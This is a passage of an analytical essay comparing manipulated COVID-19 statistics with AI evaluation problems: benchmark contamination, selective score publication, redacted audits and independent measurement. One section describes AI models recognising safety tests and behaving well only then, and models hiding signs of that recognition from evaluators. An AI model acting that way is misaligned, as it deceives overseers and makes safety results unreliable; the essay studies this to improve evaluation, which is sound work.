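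Roukema used a related method on daily infections in 78 countries and noticed that counts in some smooth periods were just below round numbers. India's count stayed just under 10,000 for several days in June 2020, and Belarus's stayed under 1,000. Countries with less press freedom tended to have smoother counts, but China's were quite noisy. Roukema also picked out an unusually smooth week in Poland just before a presidential election. That is weak evidence, because a search for the smoothest week in each of 78 countries will find some very smooth weeks by chance. *Estimation of the probability of daily fluctuations of incidence of COVID-19* found that Poland's counts varied more than expected by chance, while Moscow's varied less.

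A careful forger could pass all of these tests. Suppose a country averages 1,000 deaths a day with a variance of 10,000, and its officials divide every figure by ten before publishing. The published series has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, as a Poisson distribution would. *Using the Newcomb–Benford law* applies another common check to COVID-19 data. The check compares how often each digit comes first with the pattern in many natural data sets, where about 30% of numbers begin with 1. It wouldn't necessarily catch this forger either, because dividing by ten doesn't change the first digit.

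Smoothness checks need a long series of counts, so they are of little use for a single benchmark score. The usual worry in AI is also different, because models normally do achieve their reported scores but may have seen the answers.

### Test questions in the training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. If test questions get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can recall answers instead of working them out. Contamination can happen by accident.

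Contamination can also raise scores with relatively little data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the clean one 42.5%. A third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%, so about 3,700 leaked examples gave more than half the benefit of an 80-fold increase in clean data.

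*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four recent Chinese base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the whole question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one problem.

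The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | −16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | −1.5 |

The adjustment drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it is harsh because a good model would have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. If the models would have solved 70% of them anyway, ERNIE would keep a narrow lead over Hy3, 80.2 to 79.5. If they would have solved only half, ERNIE would still come last. The method also misses leaked questions that a model remembers in slightly different words. The original ranking is therefore unreliable, but the corrected one isn't certain either.

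Contamination didn't always affect rankings this much. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the results of 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases that tested the same skill. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. They checked their method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, and these models gained about 19 extra percentage points on the original wording.

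The two studies are compatible. If every model was trained on about the same share of a test, the scores all rise together and the ranking stays the same, just as a constant detection rate preserves the trend in case counts. ERNIE was trained on a far larger share than the other three. Results from the older models therefore don't guarantee that today's rankings are sound.

Contamination can also combine with badly designed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a popular test in which models fix real faults in public software. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a model with an otherwise correct solution would fail unless it guessed or remembered the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks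 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included details from the software's release notes. All three models that OpenAI probed, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original solutions.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. That doesn't prove memorisation, because some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete solutions could pass.

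### Choosing which score to publish

A company can also improve its published results without changing the training data, by running several tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests 27 identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The best score will average about 20 points above the model's true level. If the company publishes only that score, readers will overrate the model even though the score itself is reported accurately.

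Singh and colleagues investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private models on the site from January to March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten. Companies could test many versions and publish only the result of the one they preferred.

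To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both plausible candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena's organisers responded that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrank towards zero as new votes came in. The real experiments involved only two pairs of models, too few to contradict that estimate.

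New votes remove the benefit of luck, but a company can still choose the version that Arena's visitors like best. Arena considers this desirable because it helps developers find their best models. The disagreement is about whether a version that wins more votes is better in general. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that it may not be. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the related test had only 500 fixed questions and used an AI judge, so the result didn't show what would happen with human voters.

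Both sides had something at stake, because several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows developers to test many private versions. If a score comes from votes cast before the model's release, the site now marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores fairly well. But Arena still sends the results of unreleased models privately to their developers, so the public can't see how many versions a company tried.

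### Models that recognise a test

Health officials could manipulate a count of infections, but testing people didn't change how the virus behaved. An AI model may be able to detect from a prompt that it is being tested, for example because the scenario is implausibly neat or resembles a published benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters most for safety tests, which are supposed to show how a model will behave outside tests.

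Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel to AI models than any virus is, because their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted. Volkswagen's engineers designed this deliberately, but an AI model could learn something similar without anyone intending it. If developers reward good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well in those situations and less reliably elsewhere.

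In the simplest case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in ordinary use. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then:

**measured rate = rate in ordinary use × (1 − share of tests recognised)**

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, they will measure 0.5%. The company could report a fourfold improvement although users would see no change. If models recognised a constant share of tests, the measured trend would still be accurate, but a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests.

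OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, found more signs that the model could recognise when it was being evaluated. Good results from such a model are weaker evidence of safety than the same results from a model that can't distinguish a test from ordinary use. The finding doesn't show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use, because a model can recognise a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway, or take more risks because it treats the situation as unreal.

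Measuring the share of recognised tests is difficult too. Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, or ask the model directly. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so a count of such remarks can miss an unknown share of recognised tests. If a developer trained a model not to make the remarks, the count would fall even if the model recognised just as many tests.

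### Which defences work

Keeping test questions private is the most direct defence against contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes only its leaderboard and some sample questions. But outsiders then can't reproduce the results or look for faulty questions, which can be common, as SWE-Bench Pro showed. Trusted auditors could examine the questions without publishing them. The questions could also leak during testing, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can record every question that testers send.

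Some researchers write new questions instead of guarding old ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removed parts of test questions and asked three leading models to fill the gaps. The models succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had memorised less of the new material. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a recent publication date doesn't prove a question is new to the model, because the same material may have appeared elsewhere earlier.

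Altered questions can reveal how much a model relies on memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave two AI models 89 familiar programming tasks and then versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks were harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing one benchmark lowered scores by about 21 points even for models that researchers had not deliberately contaminated, so they subtracted a clean model's drop from the drops of other models. Paraphrases also fail to expose a model that has trained on them. In Xiao and Cheng's data, only newly written questions exposed such models.

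Independent reruns are the best remedy for selective publication. If an outside organisation decides in advance which models and tests to run, and publishes every result, a company can't pick the best of 27 scores. Singh and colleagues similarly recommended that Arena permanently publish the results of all private versions. But a rerun doesn't correct for contamination. Anyone who repeats the original 20 benchmarks on ERNIE will get roughly the same inflated average.

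Using several measures at once works only if they have different weaknesses. Reporting capacity, tests used and the speed of results together would have made Britain's testing programme harder to misjudge, because a laboratory can't improve all three by installing idle machines. ERNIE's average already combined 20 benchmarks, but they were all public, so adding more public benchmarks would have given little protection against gaming. It would be much harder to game a private test, a set of altered tasks and a record of how the model performs in real work all at once.

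None of this fully solves evaluation awareness. A model that has never seen a question may still recognise it as a test, and an independent tester's scenario can look as artificial as the developer's. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but it is most useful to compare test results with ordinary use. If a model misbehaves in 0.5% of tests and in 10% of a random sample of real tasks, something is wrong with the tests. Usually only the company that runs the model has the records to make that comparison.

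## Political and commercial control of the data

An organisation that holds the records behind an indicator can mislead people without inventing numbers, by publishing late, choosing a convenient definition, withholding a figure or ending a series. During the pandemic, governments held most of the records, and three American disputes show how differently such cases can turn out. AI companies hold most of the records about their own systems, and outsiders have much less power to inspect these than government records.

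### New York's nursing homes

In 2020 New York State counted a nursing-home resident's death as a nursing-home death only if it happened in the home. Residents who died after being sent to hospital were included in the state's overall toll but not in its nursing-home figure. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration had a reason to prefer the lower number. In March his health department had told homes not to turn patients away solely because they had COVID-19, and critics blamed that order for spreading the virus.

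The state's attorney general, Letitia James, asked 62 homes, about a tenth of the total, for deaths in both places. She reported in January 2021 that 1,914 of their residents had died of COVID-19. The health department had published 1,229 deaths for the same homes, leaving out 36% of the deaths she counted.

The place-of-death rule didn't account for the whole gap. The department's count for one home was 11 deaths, but the home reported 40 to James's investigators, 27 on the premises and 13 in hospital. The department's count was therefore 16 short even under the state's rule, which counted only deaths on the premises.

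Within hours of the report, the health commissioner released the number of residents who had died in hospital, which legislators had been requesting since the previous August. By February the state's count of deaths among long-term care residents had risen from about 8,500 to nearly 15,000. The New York Post reported that Cuomo's senior aide, Melissa DeRosa, told legislators in a private call that the administration "froze" because it feared the federal Justice Department would use the numbers against it. In 2022 the state comptroller's auditors concluded that the health department had left about 4,100 deaths out of its public nursing-home figures.

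Cuomo replied that the overall toll had been right all along. That was a fair point, but people were asking how dangerous nursing homes had been and whether state policy had made them worse. Counting by place of death is a reasonable way to avoid counting anyone twice, and the state could have kept that rule while listing nursing home residents who died in hospitals in a separate column. It withheld those figures for about half a year.

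### A new home for hospital data

On 10 July 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services told hospitals to stop sending their daily COVID-19 figures to the CDC and, from 15 July, to report them to the department's own system, either through a contractor or through their state. The CDC is part of the department, but its scientists had clashed with the White House, and The New York Times presented the move as stripping the agency of control over the data.

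The department gave practical reasons. Its spokesman said the CDC's figures were at least a week late and covered only about 85% of hospitals. Officials also needed current numbers to distribute remdesivir, a drug then in short supply. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, publicly supported the change and said his staff would still have access.

At first the data got worse. Hospitals had only a few days to switch, and the CDC's public page of hospital figures briefly disappeared. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that compiled figures from the states, warned in late July that its national hospital count had become unreliable and was probably too low. State officials and hospital associations later told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that frequent changes to the reporting rules had caused confusion.

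By December, however, the same volunteers had compared the federal figures with the states' own and judged the federal ones mostly good. The department had also begun to publish data for individual hospitals, which the CDC had not done. The new system was only part of the reason for the improvement. In the meantime, the government had made reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare, so a hospital that didn't report risked losing a large part of its income.

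The move may well have been politically motivated, but its main documented harm came from haste, and nobody has shown that the department falsified the figures. The government returned responsibility for collecting the data to the CDC in December 2022. A few months later, the CDC chose hospital admissions from this same series as its primary indicator.

New Jersey's experience suggests that politicians can centralise data without doing much damage. The Partnership for Public Service's *Retracing Steps* (2021) describes 99 local health departments there, each with authority over its own data collection and no shared definitions. In May 2020 the governor ordered all of them to use one contact-tracing system. State officials chose the software with epidemiologists, then held office hours and daily training for local staff, who soon saw the benefit of comparable data. By contrast, the hospitals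 in July received only new instructions and a deadline.

### The Florida dashboard

Rebekah Jones managed Florida's COVID-19 dashboard until the state's health department removed her in May 2020. She said her superiors had told her to alter figures so the state would look ready to reopen. The governor's office said the department had dismissed her for insubordination. Her account received national coverage, and for many people Florida became the standard example of a government that falsified its pandemic data.

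The health department's inspector general found insufficient evidence for the central allegation, that someone had told Jones to falsify figures, NBC News reported in May 2022. The dashboard's underlying data had been temporarily restricted, but the investigators considered this lawful and cleared officials of wrongdoing.

Their reasoning is more persuasive than a verdict alone. Florida also published a detailed daily report, which other staff produced from the same records. If someone had altered only the dashboard, it would have stopped matching the report, and epidemiologists, journalists and researchers could have noticed. The inspector general works inside the department under investigation, so some caution is warranted. But the allegation was specific and checkable, and the evidence didn't support it.

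Florida did withhold data in another case, which attracted far less attention. In April 2020 the Tampa Bay Times found that the state's medical examiners had counted about 10% more COVID-19 deaths than the health department. State officials then stopped the examiners from releasing their list while the state reviewed it for possible redactions. Blocking a second count is less serious than inventing numbers, but it prevents the comparison that would show whether numbers had been invented.

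### Ordinary pressures on dashboard teams

Most decisions that shape a dashboard are much more mundane than these. In spring 2021, researchers interviewed 80 people from 33 teams that ran national COVID-19 dashboards in Europe and Central Asia. A health minister, prime minister or president had usually asked for the dashboard. Government units or ministries ran 16 of the dashboards, public health institutes ran 12, and other organisations ran five.

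Many teams had to publish at a fixed hour even when the data had problems. One received its data 15 to 25 minutes before the daily deadline and had to prepare 40 million records in that time. One team had its vaccination figures ready for months but could not publish them while officials argued about what the law allowed. Several teams avoided improving their dashboards because people trusted the original version and might react badly to a change.

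Politicians mostly influenced what the teams left out. Whether people could download the full data was typically a political decision, and 21 of the 33 dashboards allowed it. Most teams didn't break down their figures by ethnicity or income, sometimes because they lacked the data but more often because of a political decision. One informant was proud that the prime minister saw new figures "at the same time as the guy down the road".

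Seventeen eligible countries did not take part because the researchers couldn't reach their teams or the teams were unavailable or uninterested. Government employees who agree to an interview also have little reason to describe interference by their own ministers. Although the interviews are good evidence of everyday pressure, they are therefore a poor basis for judging how rare manipulation was.

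### Companies as the holders of AI data

A health minister may want a lower death count but doesn't own the hospitals' records or have a financial stake in them. An AI company builds the system being assessed, runs most of the tests and stores the results. If it publishes a bad result, customers may choose a competitor, investors may lower their valuation of the company, and lawyers for an injured person may quote the result in court.

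These incentives don't all push in one direction. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest coding tasks. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited these figures and that they came days after the company filed to go public. High numbers impress investors. But in a safety report, a high number for the speed of AI research can mean the company has crossed a threshold and has to respond, so readers can't correct for the company's interest by always adjusting its figures downwards.

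METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon measure, studied the same company, and its study is the best test so far of what an outsider can do about this.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tries to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, but no payment.

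METR controlled the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether a finding depended on them. It used that right at the top of the report, writing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

| Question | What METR published | What the public can't see |
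|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
| What might slow it down? | Possible reasons why the estimate is too high or too low | Details of bottlenecks |
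| How capable will the next models be? | No figures | Internal forecasts |
| How does Anthropic divide computing power between capabilities and safety? | No finding | Everything, because Anthropic dropped this check midway |

The central estimate is very uncertain even before the redactions. A year now brings as much progress as about 16 months did before if the rate is 1.3 times the old one, or as much as three years did if it is three times. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's judgement of "about twice" therefore depends partly on evidence that nobody else can check.

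The access was still valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. An outsider who relied on public data would have lacked those scores, and the gap would have hidden the acceleration.

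METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

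The public sentence accurately summarised the central estimate. But when the uncertainty runs to tens of per cent, a 1.5% gap between an indicator and a threshold means nothing, and "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

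An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had mistakenly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The evaluators accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including their own tests of the model. They would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Without an outside reviewer, readers would have had no way to learn that the reassuring survey result contained an error.

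### Whether the redactions were justified

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. But the reason for them has some merit, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the danger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more broadly that companies should give trusted evaluators deep access because they can't safely publish everything.

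The same reason could be given for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and the public cannot tell which kind was withheld. METR can, but it depends on Anthropic for any future access and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. One member of its team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the work.

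*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the assessment came out, makes a more basic objection to relying on expert judgement. An accountant can audit a company in private because everyone agrees on what a correct set of accounts looks like. But researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an auditor has no standard to apply. Other researchers have to see the evidence and argue about it before such a standard can exist.

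Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. The company declined on 4 December, giving the same reason as before. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied that day that an argument against publishing a document is not an argument against showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His distinction is sound, because competitors learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaks, so Anthropic would need a different argument to refuse it. A British committee can't easily force an American company to comply, though. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would be harder to refuse.

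### Government evaluators

Government institutes could reduce this dependence on a company's goodwill, but the British and American ones began with much the same dependence, and they also answer to ministers. The UK's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Another minister could reverse these changes. Kyle had said in late 2024 that he wanted to make the institute more independent by law, but he left the post in September 2025 without doing so.

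AISI's access to models came from voluntary agreements. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. Access later improved a great deal. Despite ministerial control and its reliance on voluntary access, AISI has so far been willing to publish results unflattering to the companies, including that it found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But a company that disliked its findings could give it less access next time.

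The American institute belongs to the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and foreign AI systems. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Even if that finding is correct, accurate results can mislead when officials choose which companies' weaknesses to examine, as they would if a health department tested only the towns its political opponents governed.

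In 2026 AI companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge lets each company choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms, including who may redact what.

### What would protect the numbers

Legal independence made the biggest difference in New York. Voters elect the attorney general and the comptroller separately from the governor, so he couldn't dismiss either for publishing a higher count. Similarly, the UK Statistics Authority, whose chair rebuked the health secretary over testing figures, reports to parliament rather than to ministers. But independence is of limited use without access to the data. Byrne's committee is independent of Anthropic but hasn't seen the evidence. METR has seen it but isn't allowed to publish it. An AI evaluator would need a legal right to the data and the power to decide what the public may see, perhaps subject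 to appeal.

Fixed release dates stop an organisation from holding back a bad figure until attention has moved elsewhere. Britain's Office for National Statistics announces its dates in advance, and since 2017 ministers have had to wait until publication to see its figures. Fixed dates don't protect the official responsible for the figures, however. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau's scheduled release of weak employment figures and large downward revisions. AI companies mostly publish safety results when they launch a product. If they also published a fixed set of measures every quarter, including the scores of unreleased models, a missing figure would be informative.

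A published revision rule would state in advance when an organisation may change a definition and how long it must continue the old series. Under such a rule, New York could have counted deaths by place but would also have had to publish the alternative count. METR follows a version of this practice. When Anthropic prepared changes to its February report, METR published a second review but kept its original review online and recommended that people read the original.

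Outside copies of data are inexpensive, and they worked repeatedly during the pandemic. Volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project saved what states published each day, so states couldn't change old figures unnoticed. Florida's separate daily report served the same purpose for its dashboard. Companies can't give secret data to volunteers, but they could publish a digital fingerprint of each internal dataset, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters even one character. A regulator who obtained the file years later could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the original. This would protect only against rewriting, because the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the original data were right or complete.

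Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company a lead in November 2026 will probably be common knowledge, or obsolete, a year or two later. If Anthropic agreed to release METR's evidence after a fixed period, researchers could at least assess METR's judgement and decide how far to trust its next redacted report.

None of these measures helps if outsiders don't know that a record exists, and only staff can tell them that it does. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Robinson's former job makes his criticism worth taking seriously, but neither his complaint about culture nor OpenAI's general assurance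 shows whether any particular figure is wrong, so outsiders have little to check.

California's SB 53 offers a more useful route for specific complaints. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. It doesn't extend to most other staff or give the same protection to someone who goes to a newspaper.

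Such protection has to cover people who turn out to be mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds. Employees rarely have all the facts, and they will stay silent if they must prove their case before they speak. Florida's inspector general gave Jones formal whistleblower status in May 2021 and later found her claims unsupported. The finding came almost two years after her dismissal, which was far too long to wait when people were consulting the dashboard every day.

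## Measurements that do not depend on voluntary testing or reporting

COVID-19 case counts included only people who took a test and whose results were reported. Researchers also used three measures that did not depend on who sought a test or reported a result: they tested people chosen at random, compared total deaths with the number expected, and looked for the virus in sewage. These measures exposed large errors in the official counts, but each also went wrong at some point.

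### Random samples in England

England had two large random-sample surveys. *Twin peaks* (Elliott, Eales and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, REACT-1, which Imperial College London ran in 19 rounds from May 2020 to March 2022. In each round, the researchers picked people at random from the National Health Service's patient list, which covers almost everyone in England, and invited them by post. Those who agreed swabbed their own nose and throat and sent the sample to a laboratory. Over the whole study, 14 million invitations produced 2.5 million valid results, a response rate of 17.9%.

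| Dates | Valid tests | Positive tests | Estimated share of people infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July–11 August 2020 | 162,821 | 54 | 0.04% |
| 6–22 January 2021 | 167,642 | 2,282 | 1.57% |
| 5–20 January 2022 | 102,174 | 4,073 | 4.41% |
| 8–31 March 2022 | 109,181 | 6,902 | 6.37% |

The government's testing policy could not change these figures much, because the survey invited people at random. When a government closes test sites, it finds fewer cases, but a survey like REACT-1 can keep inviting the same mix of people. Doubling the number of invitations would roughly double the number of positive results without changing the expected share of results that are positive. The survey also reached people who had no reason to seek a test. In March 2022, 2.6% of participants without symptoms were infected.

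England ended most free testing on 1 April 2022. The official case count became a much less useful measure of infections, but the ONS survey continued. ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2022) shows that the share of people in England testing positive was still high in the week ending 2 April. But a government can stop funding a random survey even if it can't bias the results. REACT-1 stopped the day before free testing ended, and UK Health Security Agency's *COVID-19 surveillance and immunity studies up to March 2022* lists it among the studies whose government support finished that financial year.

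The second survey, by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), visited the same households weekly for the first month and then monthly. Participants received a £50 voucher for the first visit and £25 for each later one. An ONS evaluation reports that the survey began fieldwork about ten days after the government asked for it and had carried out more than 8.4 million swab tests by March 2022. In response to a freedom of information request, the ONS put the total cost from 2020 to 2023 at £988.5 million.

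Despite its cost, the survey was slow to show that an epidemic had changed direction. Pritchard, Vihta and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting changes in population trends in infection surveillance*, applied two statistical methods to its results, and both detected changes in the growth rate three to five weeks after they happened. The survey also left out hospitals and care homes, where many of the people most likely to die were living.

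### When people decline the invitation

Random invitations don't guarantee a random sample. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* reports response rates in the ONS survey of about 13% for households chosen from address lists and about 50% for those that had taken part in earlier surveys. REACT-1's response rate fell from 30.5% in its first round, during lockdown, to 11.7% in two rounds in 2021. *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias* (Atchison, Gilby and colleagues, 2025) reports that young people, men, ethnic minorities and people in poor areas were under-represented.

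Researchers correct for uneven response rates by giving more weight to participants from groups that respond less often. In a simple case, half the population is young, with 8% infected, and half is old, with 4% infected, so the true infection rate is 6%. If 5% of the young and 20% of the old respond, the unweighted estimate is 4.8%. Giving the two groups equal weight brings it back to 6%. But if the young people who respond are unusually careful, and only 6% of them are infected, the weighted estimate is 5%. Weighting can't correct that error because it uses the young people who responded to represent those who didn't.

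Atchison and colleagues think REACT-1 probably underestimated infections for this reason. The ONS survey found that about 7.5% of people across the UK were positive in mid-March 2022, somewhat more than REACT-1's 6.37% for England that month. Part of the gap may come from the different areas, dates and ages covered. Still, the two surveys gave similar estimates of the size of a record wave despite their different designs.

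Offering money led more people to return swabs, while rewording the invitations and reminders made little difference. In a randomised experiment, 3.4% of people aged 18 to 22 returned a swab when offered no payment. A £10 voucher raised this to 8.1%, £20 to 11.9% and £30 to 18.2%.

### Excess mortality and its baseline

Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic. Measuring it requires neither a test nor a doctor's judgement about the cause of death. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million, while countries had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths. This net figure includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed, and it is reduced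 by deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as those from flu.

For much of the world, the WHO could not calculate excess deaths by subtracting expected deaths from recorded deaths. Only 100 of its 194 member states had monthly national death counts, including just six of 47 in its Africa region. For countries without usable death data, a model predicted deaths from other variables, including reported COVID-19 deaths and test positivity. The estimates for countries with the poorest records therefore relied partly on the reported figures they were meant to replace.

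Even perfect records don't show how many people would have died without the pandemic, so that number has to be estimated. In a hypothetical country, deaths rise by 10,000 a year, from 900,000 in 2015 to 940,000 in 2019, and then reach 1,000,000 in 2020. The table compares four baselines, and its last column shows the results if 2019 had been a mild year with only 925,000 deaths.

| Baseline for 2020 | Excess deaths if 2019 was normal | Excess deaths if 2019 was mild |
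|---|---|---|
| Same as 2019 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Average of 2015–2019 | 80,000 | 83,000 |
| Straight line through 2015–2019 | 50,000 | 62,000 |
| Continuation of the change from 2018 to 2019 | 50,000 | 80,000 |

All these answers use the same number of deaths in 2020. Using the average overestimates the excess because it ignores the rising trend, while the last method treats one mild winter as the start of a decline. The excess is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in the baseline causes a large error in the excess. If the correct baseline is 950,000, setting it 1% too low raises the excess by 19%.

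The WHO made a mistake of this kind in May 2022, when it estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany. The World Mortality Dataset, an independent collection, gave 85,123. The WHO had wrongly considered Germany's death records for 2016 to 2018 incomplete and scaled them up, so deaths appeared to fall in 2019. It then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, which projected that fall into the pandemic years. With unadjusted data and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000.

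*Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* (Ferenci, 2023) tested such methods on simulated deaths, for which the right answer was known. The average of past years was the worst choice in almost every case. A straight line could do very well, but its accuracy depended heavily on the starting year. Splines worked if they were not too flexible. Ferenci recommends plotting the data and the projection before trusting any result, a check that would have exposed the German error.

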